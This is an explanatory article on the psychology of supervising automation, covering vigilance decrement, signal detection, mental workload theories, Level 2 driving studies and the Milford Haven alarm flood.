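# Psychological risks of supervising automation: boredom, inattention, overload, mistaken expectations and over-reliance

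## What supervising an automated system asks of a person

In supervisory control, a machine does a task and a person, the supervisor, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Pilots using an autopilot, power station operators and drivers of cars that steer themselves all work this way. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have found since the 1940s that people perform this role poorly, even though it looks easy because the machine needs no help most of the time.

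The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) replace the subordinates with a computer. Under their strict definition, the computer closes the control loop by itself, which means it senses the state of the world, acts on it, senses the result and adjusts its actions. The person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information. A looser definition also covers computers that only condense data for display or expand a command into detailed steps.

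Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience. In a car that steers itself, the driver decides where to use the automation, switches it on and sets a speed, monitors how it performs, brakes or steers if it fails, and remembers the failure for next time.

Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, divide ordinary driving into three layers: moment-to-moment steering and speed control, tactical decisions such as changing lane or avoiding an obstacle, and strategic decisions such as choosing a route. Drivers monitor the road at every layer as part of controlling the car. In a crosswind, for example, a driver notices the wind because they have to steer against it. When the car takes over the steering and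 pedals, monitoring becomes a separate task that requires no action when all goes well.

### Levels of driving automation

The standard vocabulary for automation in cars comes from the engineering standards body SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation on all roads in all conditions). A level describes the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here because they differ in what the human must do.

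At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. A common example combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. According to the SAE chart reproduced in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the driver must "constantly supervise" these features and steer, brake or accelerate as needed for safety. The human still counts as driving, even with both feet off the pedals. The definition does not require the car to alert the driver when it reaches its limits, so the driver has to notice when this happens.

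At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself in set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may look away but must stay available to take over when asked.

Level 4, high automation, removes that duty too. Within set conditions, the car drives itself and needs no human to take over. The usual example is a driverless taxi confined to one district. In *A human factors perspective on automated driving*, Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues (2017) explain that, unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 4 system keeps driving even if the human does not respond to a request to take over.

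These levels describe what a person is supposed to do. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control but "still has the role of driver". Whether people can do what Level 2 requires is a separate, psychological question. Neville Stanton, one of twelve researchers whom Kyriakidis and colleagues interviewed in 2015, said that expecting drivers to monitor constantly and step in correctly is one of the major challenges in designing automated vehicles.

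### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why the role goes badly, predates partly automated cars. It is mainly about industrial process plants, where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by for abnormal conditions.

Bainbridge argues that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. She called what remains "an arbitrary collection of tasks", because nobody chose them to suit a person or to fit together, and the designer may have provided little support for them. These tasks amount to checking that the automation works and, when it does not, taking over or calling somebody who can.

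Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and automation removes the practice that maintains it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack this skill. Operators usually have to take over because something has already gone wrong, when they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

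Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of sustained watching to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because companies install computers to decide faster than a person can and to weigh more variables. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

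It follows that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because it gives its operators the least practice.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, and she was writing about control rooms, where an operator may have minutes to work out what has happened. A driver whose car drifts out of its lane at motorway speed has about a few seconds. For failures that unfold that quickly, Bainbridge did not rely on human takeover. She wrote that such a process needs a dependable automatic response, and that engineers should not build it if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

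### Situation awareness and being "out of the loop"

Bainbridge argues that an operator who must take over in a hurry lacks knowledge of the process that takes time to build. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They developed predictions and decisions about the process, which were more useful than raw readings.

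Later researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, or an understanding of what is going on, what it means and what will probably happen next. They say that a person who has lost it by handing the task to a machine is "out of the loop", where the loop is the cycle of seeing, acting and seeing the effect. Merat and Louw write that leaving a task to automation for a long time is likely to cause reduced monitoring, drowsiness, loss of skill and loss of situation awareness.

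They also describe a driving-simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. Each participant completed two drives. In one, they read words on roadside message signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they also performed a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift. When the automation failed during the drive with the screen task, participants left their lane more often, took longer to resume control and moved their eyes more erratically, apparently searching both the road and the dashboard for an explanation. The experiment shows that looking away from the road impairs a driver's response to a failure, but it doesn't establish what happens when drivers keep their eyes on the road while their minds wander.

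### Mackworth's clock test

The laboratory study of watching began with a problem in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers were searching for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, reports that these trained and motivated observers missed more and more of the radar blips they were looking for as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for an investigation, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simplified version of the job.

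His participants watched a blank clock face on which a single hand moved in small, equal steps. Now and then the hand made a larger jump, which they had to report. Over the two-hour session, accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals during a continuous watch the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments reproduced it. In a 1974 review of such experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

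Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

A drop of about 10 percent falls well short of Bainbridge's claim that effective watching becomes impossible after half an hour. People in these experiments keep detecting most signals, or at least around half of them. But the signals are more frequent than in real automation. Three performance curves that the 2025 review reproduces come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, whereas a driver may go weeks without seeing a serious failure.

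### Hits, misses and false alarms

A supervisor's detection rate can fall for more than one reason, and signal detection theory separates these reasons. Reporting a real fault is a hit, failing to report it is a miss, and reporting a fault when there is none is a false alarm.

The theory treats each event as producing some amount of evidence in the observer's mind. Harmless events produce amounts that scatter around one average, faults produce amounts that scatter around a higher one, and the two spreads overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the spreads. It measures how well the observer can tell a fault from a harmless event. The response criterion is the amount of evidence the observer demands before reporting a fault. If the spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide, researchers can calculate sensitivity from the hit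 rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. An observer with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms has a *d′* of 1 − (−1) = 2.

Suppose a supervisor with that sensitivity watches 1,000 events, of which 10 are faults. The outcome depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Faults caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
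|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two averages | about 8 | about 157 |
| At the average for a fault | 5 | about 23 |
| Where misses and false alarms together are fewest | about 1 | fewer than 1 |

With the midway criterion, only about one report in twenty is correct. A driver who brakes for nothing nineteen times out of twenty will soon demand more evidence before braking, and the more evidence they demand, the more real faults they will miss. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the best policy would be to catch about one fault in ten. In a car a miss can be far worse, which is a reason to accept many needless interventions, but few drivers would put up with 157 of them. The difficulty arises because faults are rare. If half the events were faults, the same person using the midway criterion would still catch 84 percent of them, and about five reports in six would be correct.

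In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. They varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2 to 36 percent. When larger disks were rarer, people reported fewer of them and raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect if they required stronger evidence before responding.

Researchers still disagree about what changes during a long watch. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers become more reluctant to report signals. That same year, Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity on a clock task. Jerison and Pickett suggested that observers stop attending to the display for part of the time, which lowers both hits and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two causes. *Vigilance and Target Detection* argues that sensitivity truly falls only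 in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, rapid events or a load on memory. *The vigilance decrement* casts doubt on some of those cases too, partly because many of the studies recorded few false alarms. The distinction matters in practice for supervisors because a driver who sees a hazard and hesitates needs different help from one who never saw it.

### Measuring mental workload

Mental workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it in three ways.

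The simplest way to measure workload is a questionnaire. The most widely used, the NASA Task Load Index, asks people to rate a task on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. It is cheap, but people usually fill it in afterwards, and a single rating can merge a long dull stretch with a short frantic one.

Another method adds a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. A more demanding main task leaves less capacity for the button, so responses slow down. But slow responses can also mean that the person has become less alert. In 1958 Jenkins had people watch a Mackworth-style clock while answering occasional light flashes. Over the session they detected fewer targets and answered the flashes more slowly, although the task had not become harder. Interrupting the task for 30 seconds in every five minutes markedly reduced both effects.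 A secondary task can also change what it measures by giving a bored supervisor something to do.

Physiological measures include heart rate, pupil size, brain activity and stress hormones. They can track a person continuously without interrupting the task, but they also respond to light, movement and emotion. Because each method has a different weakness, studies that use different methods can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same job demands too little or too much.

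Researchers have offered four main explanations for why people supervise automation badly. The first is underload, in which people have so little to do that their attention drifts. The second is overload, because sustained watching is tiring and a sudden takeover can demand more than a person can manage in the time available. The third is that supervisors misunderstand what the automation can do and fail to step in because they expect it to handle the problem. The fourth is learned over-reliance, in which people learn to check the machine too rarely after it has performed well for a long time.

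## The first explanation: supervisors have too little to do

Engineers usually automate a task to make it easier. On the underload view, the task becomes so easy that people stop attending to it and have little attention ready when the machine fails. Young and Stanton point out in *Attention and automation* that many jobs are too demanding only in exceptional circumstances, so automation mostly relieves people of demands they could already meet. In a modern airliner, automation can leave pilots with too little to do during cruise and give them more to handle at take-off and landing, when they are already busy.

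Experiments going back to 1969 support part of this view. Young and Stanton cite five studies in which people who controlled a system by hand consistently detected its failures better than people who only monitored it. But early researchers explained the difference by suggesting that people who operate the controls can feel how the system responds, which may help them understand it. Underload theorists therefore have to show both that automation lowers workload and that low workload itself harms attention.

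### How much work automation removes

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of simulator and on-road studies. In 32 studies, drivers rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index or a similar questionnaire, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 percent. In 12 studies, drivers worked through tasks on a screen in the car at their own pace, and the researchers expressed the number completed as a percentage of the number completed in manual driving.

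| | Self-rated workload | Screen tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 43.5% | 100% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 38.6% | 112% |
| Automated speed and steering | 22.7% | 261% |

Automating speed alone changed little. A driver who still steers has to look at the road and correct the car's course at least every three seconds, which leaves little time for anything else. Once the car also steers, the driver can look away for much longer.

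These figures cover more than Level 2 driving, because De Winter and colleagues counted any system that controlled both speed and steering as highly automated, whether or not the driver had to watch the road. A driver who is free to read has less to do than one who must look out for failures. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) cites a later meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi that compared manual driving with Level 2 and found no significant drop in workload. Vasta and Biondi suggest that workload may fall only for drivers who are used to the automation, or late in a long drive. If so, short experiments with first-time users would understate the drop.

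Lower workload does not always mean poorer attention either, because drivers can use the attention that automation frees to watch the road. De Winter and colleagues found that automation could improve situation awareness when drivers were instructed or otherwise motivated to look for objects around them. When drivers took up other activities, their situation awareness was worse than in manual driving.

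Many researchers assume that less work means less attention. *Psychological constructs in driving automation* (Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 43 papers and recorded each claim that one psychological factor influences another. The most common claim, with 13 mentions, was that higher mental workload increases attention. The count included the papers' own inferences and their references to earlier work, so it shows how widespread the belief is but little about how well researchers have tested it.

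### Low arousal and passive fatigue

The oldest underload theories concern arousal, the general level of activation from drowsiness to agitation. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes the idea that a repetitive task reduces activity in the brainstem and thalamus, deep in the brain, and that the observer needs this activity to pick out a rare signal from a stream of harmless ones.

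A related idea in driving research is passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from monitoring with almost nothing to do. It differs from active fatigue, which comes from prolonged demanding work such as hours of driving in heavy traffic, and from sleep-related fatigue, which comes from lack of sleep or the time of day. A well-rested driver can therefore become passively fatigued because a trip is uneventful.

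According to *Underload on the Road*, vigilance is most likely to decline when a task is long and undemanding and the events to watch for are rare. A motorway trip at Level 2 meets all of these conditions. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes how, as vigilance declines, the driver tends to become more prone to drowsiness and distraction, and is then likely to stop monitoring and do something else. The driver may pick up a phone partly to stay awake, although this takes their eyes off the road.

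A tired driver may still be able to do the task. Young and Stanton cite work by Desmond, Matthews and colleagues in which people prone to stress or fatigue performed worse when a task was easy. Their explanation is that these people failed to make the extra effort needed to make up for their tiredness. A driver can tell on a difficult road that they need to try harder, but has no such cue on an empty motorway.

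Low arousal cannot be the whole explanation. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that arousal theories do not explain why people find watching effortful, tiring and stressful, which is the starting point of the overload view. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, a study of the brain's electrical responses to events, reports reduced attention within short periods of automation, when passive fatigue would have had little time to build up.

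### Boredom and mind-wandering

Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to engage with something but being unable to. It differs from low arousal because a bored person can be wide awake and restless. They still have attention to give, but the task does not hold it, so they look for something that will.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* explains how boredom might lead to missed signals. People bored by a monotonous task gradually withdraw from it until they are doing it mindlessly. According to theories of mind-wandering, their attention moves to thoughts unrelated to the task, which can happen while they are still looking at the display. This shift may even be adaptive, because a person may gain more from thinking about something else when the surroundings offer nothing new.

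The same review lists evidence for this explanation. People sometimes do worse on an undemanding task than when they perform two tasks at once. They report being off task more often as a session goes on. When experimenters made a task more engaging or varied, performance improved. The reports of off-task thought are the weakest part of this evidence, because people have to notice that their mind has wandered before they can report it. A rise in mind-wandering alongside a fall in performance also doesn't show that one caused the other, since tiredness could produce both.

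Operators of unmanned aircraft report a great deal of boredom. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that recreated their working conditions. Participants spent four hours supervising several simulated vehicles. An algorithm scheduled the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly, and needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the session, and they became less able to keep their attention on the task over the four hours.

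The results for individual participants are harder to fit into a simple underload account. The best performer paid full or partial attention to the task for most of the session, but the second-best scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He kept returning to the task often enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently, but say nobody yet knows how often to switch or for how long.

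This strategy suits jobs in which the operator can safely leave a problem until the next check. A car at motorway speed covers about 30 metres every second, so a driver who checks the road at intervals could easily miss an entire emergency. The study also observed successful participants who happened to switch attention this way, rather than assigning people to do it, so others who try it may do worse.

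Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues ran a later experiment, reported in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (2012). Each participant completed one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for operators who were distracted for much of the time, but less suitable for those who could keep their attention on the task for long periods.

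Researchers disagree about whether this boredom is avoidable, and *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) contrasts two positions. Hancock attributes the vigilance decrement to typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control. Real workplaces need not share those features. Warm and his colleagues reply that automation turns an active controller into a monitor however good the display is, which makes a decrement more likely. If Hancock is right, better design could remove much of the problem, whereas Warm's position implies that designers would have to give the person a different job.

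### Malleable attentional resources theory

A bored or drowsy driver who notices an emergency may not be able to perform normally at once. Young and Stanton (2002) proposed an explanation called malleable attentional resources theory, in which a person's attentional capacity grows and shrinks with the demands of the task. A driver who has had little to do would therefore have less capacity available when the emergency occurs.

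Young and Stanton argue that attentional capacity shrinks to fit an easy task, so a person doing one has less in reserve than it seems. They describe this as the converse of the saying that work expands to fill the time available. Experimenters in applied attention research usually assume instead that capacity stays the same throughout a session, though it may vary slowly with age, mood or arousal. On that assumption, performance declines only when the demands of the task approach the limit, and a person with an easy task has plenty in reserve.

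Suppose, for illustration, that dealing with a sudden failure takes 70 units of attention. A driver who has been steering through moderate traffic has a capacity of 80 and copes. After a long quiet stretch with the automation on, the same driver's capacity has shrunk to 40, even if the driver has been watching the road the whole time. The same failure is now too much to handle.

To test the theory, Young and Stanton needed to estimate capacity separately from workload. They gave participants a secondary task and recorded where they looked. They then calculated what they call the attention ratio:

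attention ratio = correct responses on the secondary task ÷ total time spent looking at that task

Dividing correct answers by looking time matters because automation gives drivers more time to look at the secondary task. Suppose a driver gives 20 correct answers in 40 seconds of looking during manual driving, and 45 in 120 seconds of looking with the automation on. The total has more than doubled, but the rate has fallen from one correct answer every 2 seconds to one every 2.7 seconds. If capacity were fixed, an easier main task should not make the driver slower at the secondary task.

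Young and Stanton found that the ratio rose and fell with mental workload. When workload was low, participants got less done for each second they spent looking at the secondary task. Young and Stanton took this as initial support for the theory.

The ratio could have fallen even if capacity had not changed. A driver who is steering has to answer quickly and look back at the road. When the car steers, the driver can look at the screen for as long as they like, and may work more slowly because there is no hurry. The experiment also took place during normal operation, whereas the theory matters most for what happens after a failure. Young and Stanton named a study of drivers taking back control in a failure as the next step.

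If the theory is correct, it undermines a standard method of measuring workload. Researchers who use a secondary task generally assume that a person's total capacity is constant, so whatever the main task does not use is available for the secondary task. Under the theory, total capacity changes. Drivers who complete 261 percent as many screen tasks have an easier main task, but that figure would not measure how much attention they could give to an emergency.

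Young and Birrell's *Task pre-loading* uses the theory to suggest countering underload by giving people tasks in advance, so that their capacity is not reduced when demand suddenly rises. This is unusual because most designers try to keep the workload as low as possible until the person has to act.

### What Level 2 drivers see and when they act

Drivers look at the road less when the car is steering. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) cites a study by Morando and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 76 percent of the time in manual driving and 64 percent in partially automated driving. Drivers may also look at something without taking it in, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In an earlier experiment by Strayer and colleagues, people talking on a phone while driving were as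 likely to look at roadside billboards as people who were only driving, but they recognised fewer of them afterwards.

Jalal Eddine and colleagues used a similar method to test whether partial automation has this effect. Twenty-seven volunteers drove a simulator for about ten minutes manually and ten minutes with Level 2 automation, passing ten billboards each time. They then took a surprise test on which logos they had seen. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise the logos later, so they were taking in more information that had nothing to do with driving.

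This fits the underload view well, since drivers with attention to spare appear to have used it to look at advertisements. Jalal Eddine and colleagues suggest that the extra attention to the roadside makes drivers worse at supervising the car, but their experiment did not test this. The drivers had no vehicle ahead of them, and a driver on an empty, straight road may be able to read billboards without missing anything important.

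*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) measured drivers' responses to hazards. Forty-eight people drove a simulated town route four times, twice manually and twice with automation that kept the car in its lane at 30 miles per hour. The researchers told them that the automation could not detect hazards, so they would have to intervene. Each drive included three events that became hazards and three similar-looking events that did not.

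There was no significant difference in how soon drivers looked at the real hazards. In one of the harmless events, where a pedestrian approached from the left, drivers using the automation looked about half a second earlier. But they acted later in all three real hazards. The table gives the average time at which drivers braked or steered, relative to when the hazard developed.

| Hazard | Manual driving | Hands-off Level 2 |
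|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

The delays range from about 0.6 to just over 1 second. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 13 metres in a second. Drivers in manual control were also more likely to slow down or steer for pedestrians who then stopped at the kerb, which suggests they were acting on what might happen next.

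Underload is only one possible reason for the delay. Each drive lasted about nine minutes, with an event roughly every minute, so the participants had little time to become bored. Lee and colleagues point out that automation breaks the link between eye and hand in manual driving, where each look at the road guides the next movement of the wheel. They cite another recent study in which drivers responded faster to unannounced failures when they kept their hands on the wheel. Drivers with their hands and feet away from the controls also have further to move, and those who know that braking will switch the automation off may wait until they are sure they need to brake.

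Some failures are hard to notice because nothing dramatic appears. In a driving experiment by de Winter and Stanton, participants using imperfect automation reacted quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian and a braking car ahead, but often did not react when the automation failed and their own car was travelling slowly. A pedestrian in the road attracts even an inattentive driver's attention, but the driver has to be thinking about how fast the car should be going to notice that it is going too slowly.

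### Does the inverted U explain too much?

Much of this research draws on a curve named after the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson. In 1908 they trained mice to tell a light passage from a dark one, using electric shocks of different strengths. When the two were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with shocks of medium strength. Later psychologists extended the finding to a general relation between arousal and performance, in which performance is best at some middle level of arousal and poor when arousal is very low or very high. The graph looks like an upside-down U. Underload theorists draw a similar curve for mental workload.

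A curve of this shape can fit almost any result because it does not specify where the peak is, and the peak may differ between tasks and between people. A researcher can say that a supervisor who misses a failure on a quiet road had too little arousal, that one who misses a failure in heavy traffic had too much, and that one who responds well had about the right amount. These results don't test the explanation, since it would have fitted the opposite results equally well.

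Measuring arousal or workload directly is of limited help, because physiological measures also respond to other things. Researchers also disagree about which side of the curve a quiet road belongs on. *Mental workload and driving* describes a model in which a long, monotonous motorway raises the driver's workload, because staying awake takes effort. Another theory counts the same trip as underload.

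One reply explains the curve by two separate processes. Young and Stanton describe a suggestion that as arousal rises, attentional resources increase while the capacity of working memory, which holds information for immediate use, decreases. Performance depends on both, so it is best at intermediate levels of arousal. Researchers can measure the two processes separately to check whether each changes in the predicted direction, which is a stricter test than fitting a curve to performance alone.

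Malleable attentional resources theory makes predictions that a fixed-capacity theory does not. If capacity is malleable, a moderate increase in an easy workload should improve performance, whereas with a fixed capacity it should make no difference. Drivers should also handle a sudden failure worse after very low workload than after moderate workload, even when the failure is identical and within their normal ability. If both groups did equally well, that would count against the theory. Young and Stanton cite several studies from the 1990s in which workload and performance rose together. The theory would explain those results, but the studies are older than the theory, so they were not designed to test it.

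The theory can still be adjusted to fit many results, because Young and Stanton do not specify how low the workload has to be before capacity shrinks, how quickly it shrinks, or how long it takes to recover. If drivers took over successfully after ten quiet minutes, a defender could say that ten minutes was too short. An experimenter could rule out that reply by fixing the length of the quiet period in advance, varying it between groups and comparing how well each group handles the same failure.

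## The second explanation: supervision demands too much

The overload view claims both that steady monitoring is hard work, even while the automation runs perfectly, and that a failure creates a sudden burst of work. These claims need separate evidence, because a driver who finds an hour of monitoring restful may still be unable to cope with the five seconds after a warning.

### Monitoring as hard mental work

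Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argue that watching for rare signals is demanding and that these demands explain the vigilance decrement. Psychologists had long regarded the task as undemanding, and many attributed the decrement to low arousal.

Their explanation is resource depletion, where "resources" means a person's limited capacity to process information. An observer uses some of this capacity to judge whether each new event is a signal. During a continuous watch, the observer uses it up faster than the brain can restore it, so less is available for each judgement and the observer misses more signals.

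Suppose an observer starts with 100 units of attention, uses 5 a minute and recovers 3. After 20 minutes, 60 units remain. If events arrive faster and the observer uses 7 a minute, only 20 remain. The theory therefore predicts that a more demanding watch will produce a steeper decline. Malleable attentional resources theory also holds that capacity can shrink, but during a quiet drive, because the driver is using too little of it.

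Some researchers have linked resource depletion to ego depletion, an idea from social psychology that self-control draws on a general store of willpower. Helton and Russell (2015) reject the link. They say the decline affects specific resources for executive processing, the mental work of directing attention and controlling one's actions. This would help explain why Mackworth's participants did no better when he urged them to be especially attentive.

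Warm and his co-authors cite evidence that people rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high, and higher still when the task requires more processing. People also become less engaged and more distressed during a watch, especially a difficult one. Grier et al. (2003) likewise describe vigilance tasks as demanding and stressful, and regard high workload as a sign that performance fails because people lose resources rather than arousal.

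Other evidence comes from comparing two types of task. In a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs is on the display, as when they look at two lines and report whether one is longer. In a successive task, the observer has to compare the display with a remembered standard, for example by reporting when both lines are longer than usual. Successive tasks demand more of memory, and performance on them suffers more when conditions make watching harder. Supervising a car involves successive judgements. To judge whether the car is closer to the lane marking than usual, for example, a driver has to remember where it usually runs.

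### Blood flow during a watch

Resource theory faces an objection much like the one to the inverted U. If a drop in performance is the only sign that resources have run low, the theory only redescribes that drop and doesn't explain it. Its supporters need a measure of resources that doesn't depend on performance.

*Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) proposes using the speed of blood flow in the brain as a measure of brain activity. Active brain tissue produces more carbon dioxide, which widens the blood vessels and increases the flow. An ultrasound device worn on a headband can track the flow continuously while a person works. It can only show which half of the brain is active, not where within that half, but it lets people move about, unlike most brain scanners.

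The article describes an experiment, published by Mayleben and colleagues in 1998, in which observers watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes. Some performed a simultaneous task and others a successive one. Pilot work had ensured that the two tasks were equally difficult for a fresh observer. Detection and blood flow fell together over the half hour. Blood flow was higher overall in the successive task, as the theory predicts for a task that needs more resources.

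Sitting in front of a dull display for half an hour is unlikely to explain the fall in blood flow. Mayleben and colleagues had another group look at the same lines for the same time without a task, and that group's blood flow stayed stable. A general change in heart output or blood pressure is also an unlikely cause, because the effects were stronger in the right half of the brain, and a change in the whole circulation should affect both sides equally.

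This is good evidence that observers' brains do less work as a watch goes on, but it does not establish why. Blood flow might fall because observers get bored, start thinking about other things and put less effort into the task. The comparison group cannot rule this out, because people with no task have no task effort to reduce.

The decline can also begin quickly. Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2007), in *The abbreviated vigilance task and cerebral hemo-dynamics*, found that performance dropped significantly during a 12-minute watch. If depletion is the cause, resources must run low within minutes.

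A more practical test is to warn observers before each signal. Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman report that the decrement disappears when these warnings are consistent and accurate. Resource theorists can explain this easily, because observers who trust the warnings can rest between signals. Supervisors of imperfect automation seldom get such warnings, because a system that could reliably predict its own failures would leave them much less to detect.

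### What a supervising driver has to track

Ronald McLeod, a professor of engineering psychology, argues that a driver supervising a car has a more complicated job than laboratory observers, who usually look for one kind of signal. According to *The psychology of self-driving cars*, a publisher's announcement of his book *Transitioning to Autonomy*, the driver has to keep in mind what the car is doing and what it can and cannot do. For each hazard on the road, the driver must also judge whether the car has detected it and decide within moments whether to intervene. McLeod considers this a heavier mental load than manual driving in many ways.

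He gives an example from his own car, which he first drove in Glasgow's rush hour with no training in its automated features. As he approached slow traffic, the car did not slow down. He could see the queue but had no way to tell whether the car had detected it, and did not know how long to wait before taking control.

A driver who waits to see whether the automation will brake has less distance left in which to slow down. A car travelling at 70 mph towards traffic moving at 20 mph gets about 22 metres closer every second, so a three-second wait uses up about 67 metres. Braking immediately is safer, but a driver who does so every time gets little use out of the automation. In manual driving, the driver doesn't face this decision, because they know they have to brake themselves.

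McLeod identifies demands but does not measure them. He was also new to the car, and a driver who has seen it slow for a hundred queues may hardly think about the next one. That driver has less work but may be less prepared for a queue that the car fails to detect.

### Hazard detection over a 40-minute drive

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether the vigilance decrement occurs in an automated car. Participants sat in a driving simulator for 40 minutes while the car kept its lane and speed. Their only job was to watch for vehicles stopped at junctions with their front ends sticking out into the participant's lane, a hazard the automation could not detect. Other vehicles had stopped at a safe distance, so participants had to judge the position of each one.

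The detection rate fell steeply during the drive, and participants took longer to respond to the hazards they did detect. False alarms stayed roughly level, which suggests that participants lost sensitivity to hazards rather than becoming more reluctant to respond. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and distressing, and said it was hard to stay engaged.

In a follow-up with 60 drivers, accuracy dropped 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019).

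The 2018 experiment could not show how much of the decline was due to the automation, because people also tire when they drive manually. The same researchers later compared the two conditions in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) and found that supervising added to the decline.

It is less clear how much of this applies to real roads. Cabrall et al. (2016) compared published experiments on driving vigilance with the classic vigilance decrement and found little overlap. They also found major differences between the instructions and conditions in simulators and those on real roads. The task in Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's study resembles Mackworth's clock more than it resembles most driving. Participants inspected a long series of similar objects and knew exactly what a hazard would look like. Real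 drivers meet fewer and more varied hazards, which could make each one harder to recognise but watching for them less of a strain.

### Alarm floods

The claim that failures bring a sudden burst of work is based partly on industrial accidents, where investigators can count how many things operators had to handle. It does not depend on any theory of vigilance.

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reported in 1997 that a valve had been shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms.

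That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds. Even if the two operators had split them evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and respond. Most of the alarms did not help them find the fault. The displays also lacked an overview of the process that would have let the operators compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out.

Engineers call this an alarm flood. It happens because designers attach alarms to individual measurements, such as the pressure in one vessel or the level in another. Each alarm may be sensible by itself, but the parts of a plant affect one another, so one blocked outlet can push dozens of measurements past their limits within minutes. The operators then have to find the cause among many alarms about its consequences. Their workload rises with the number of alarms, when they most need time to think.

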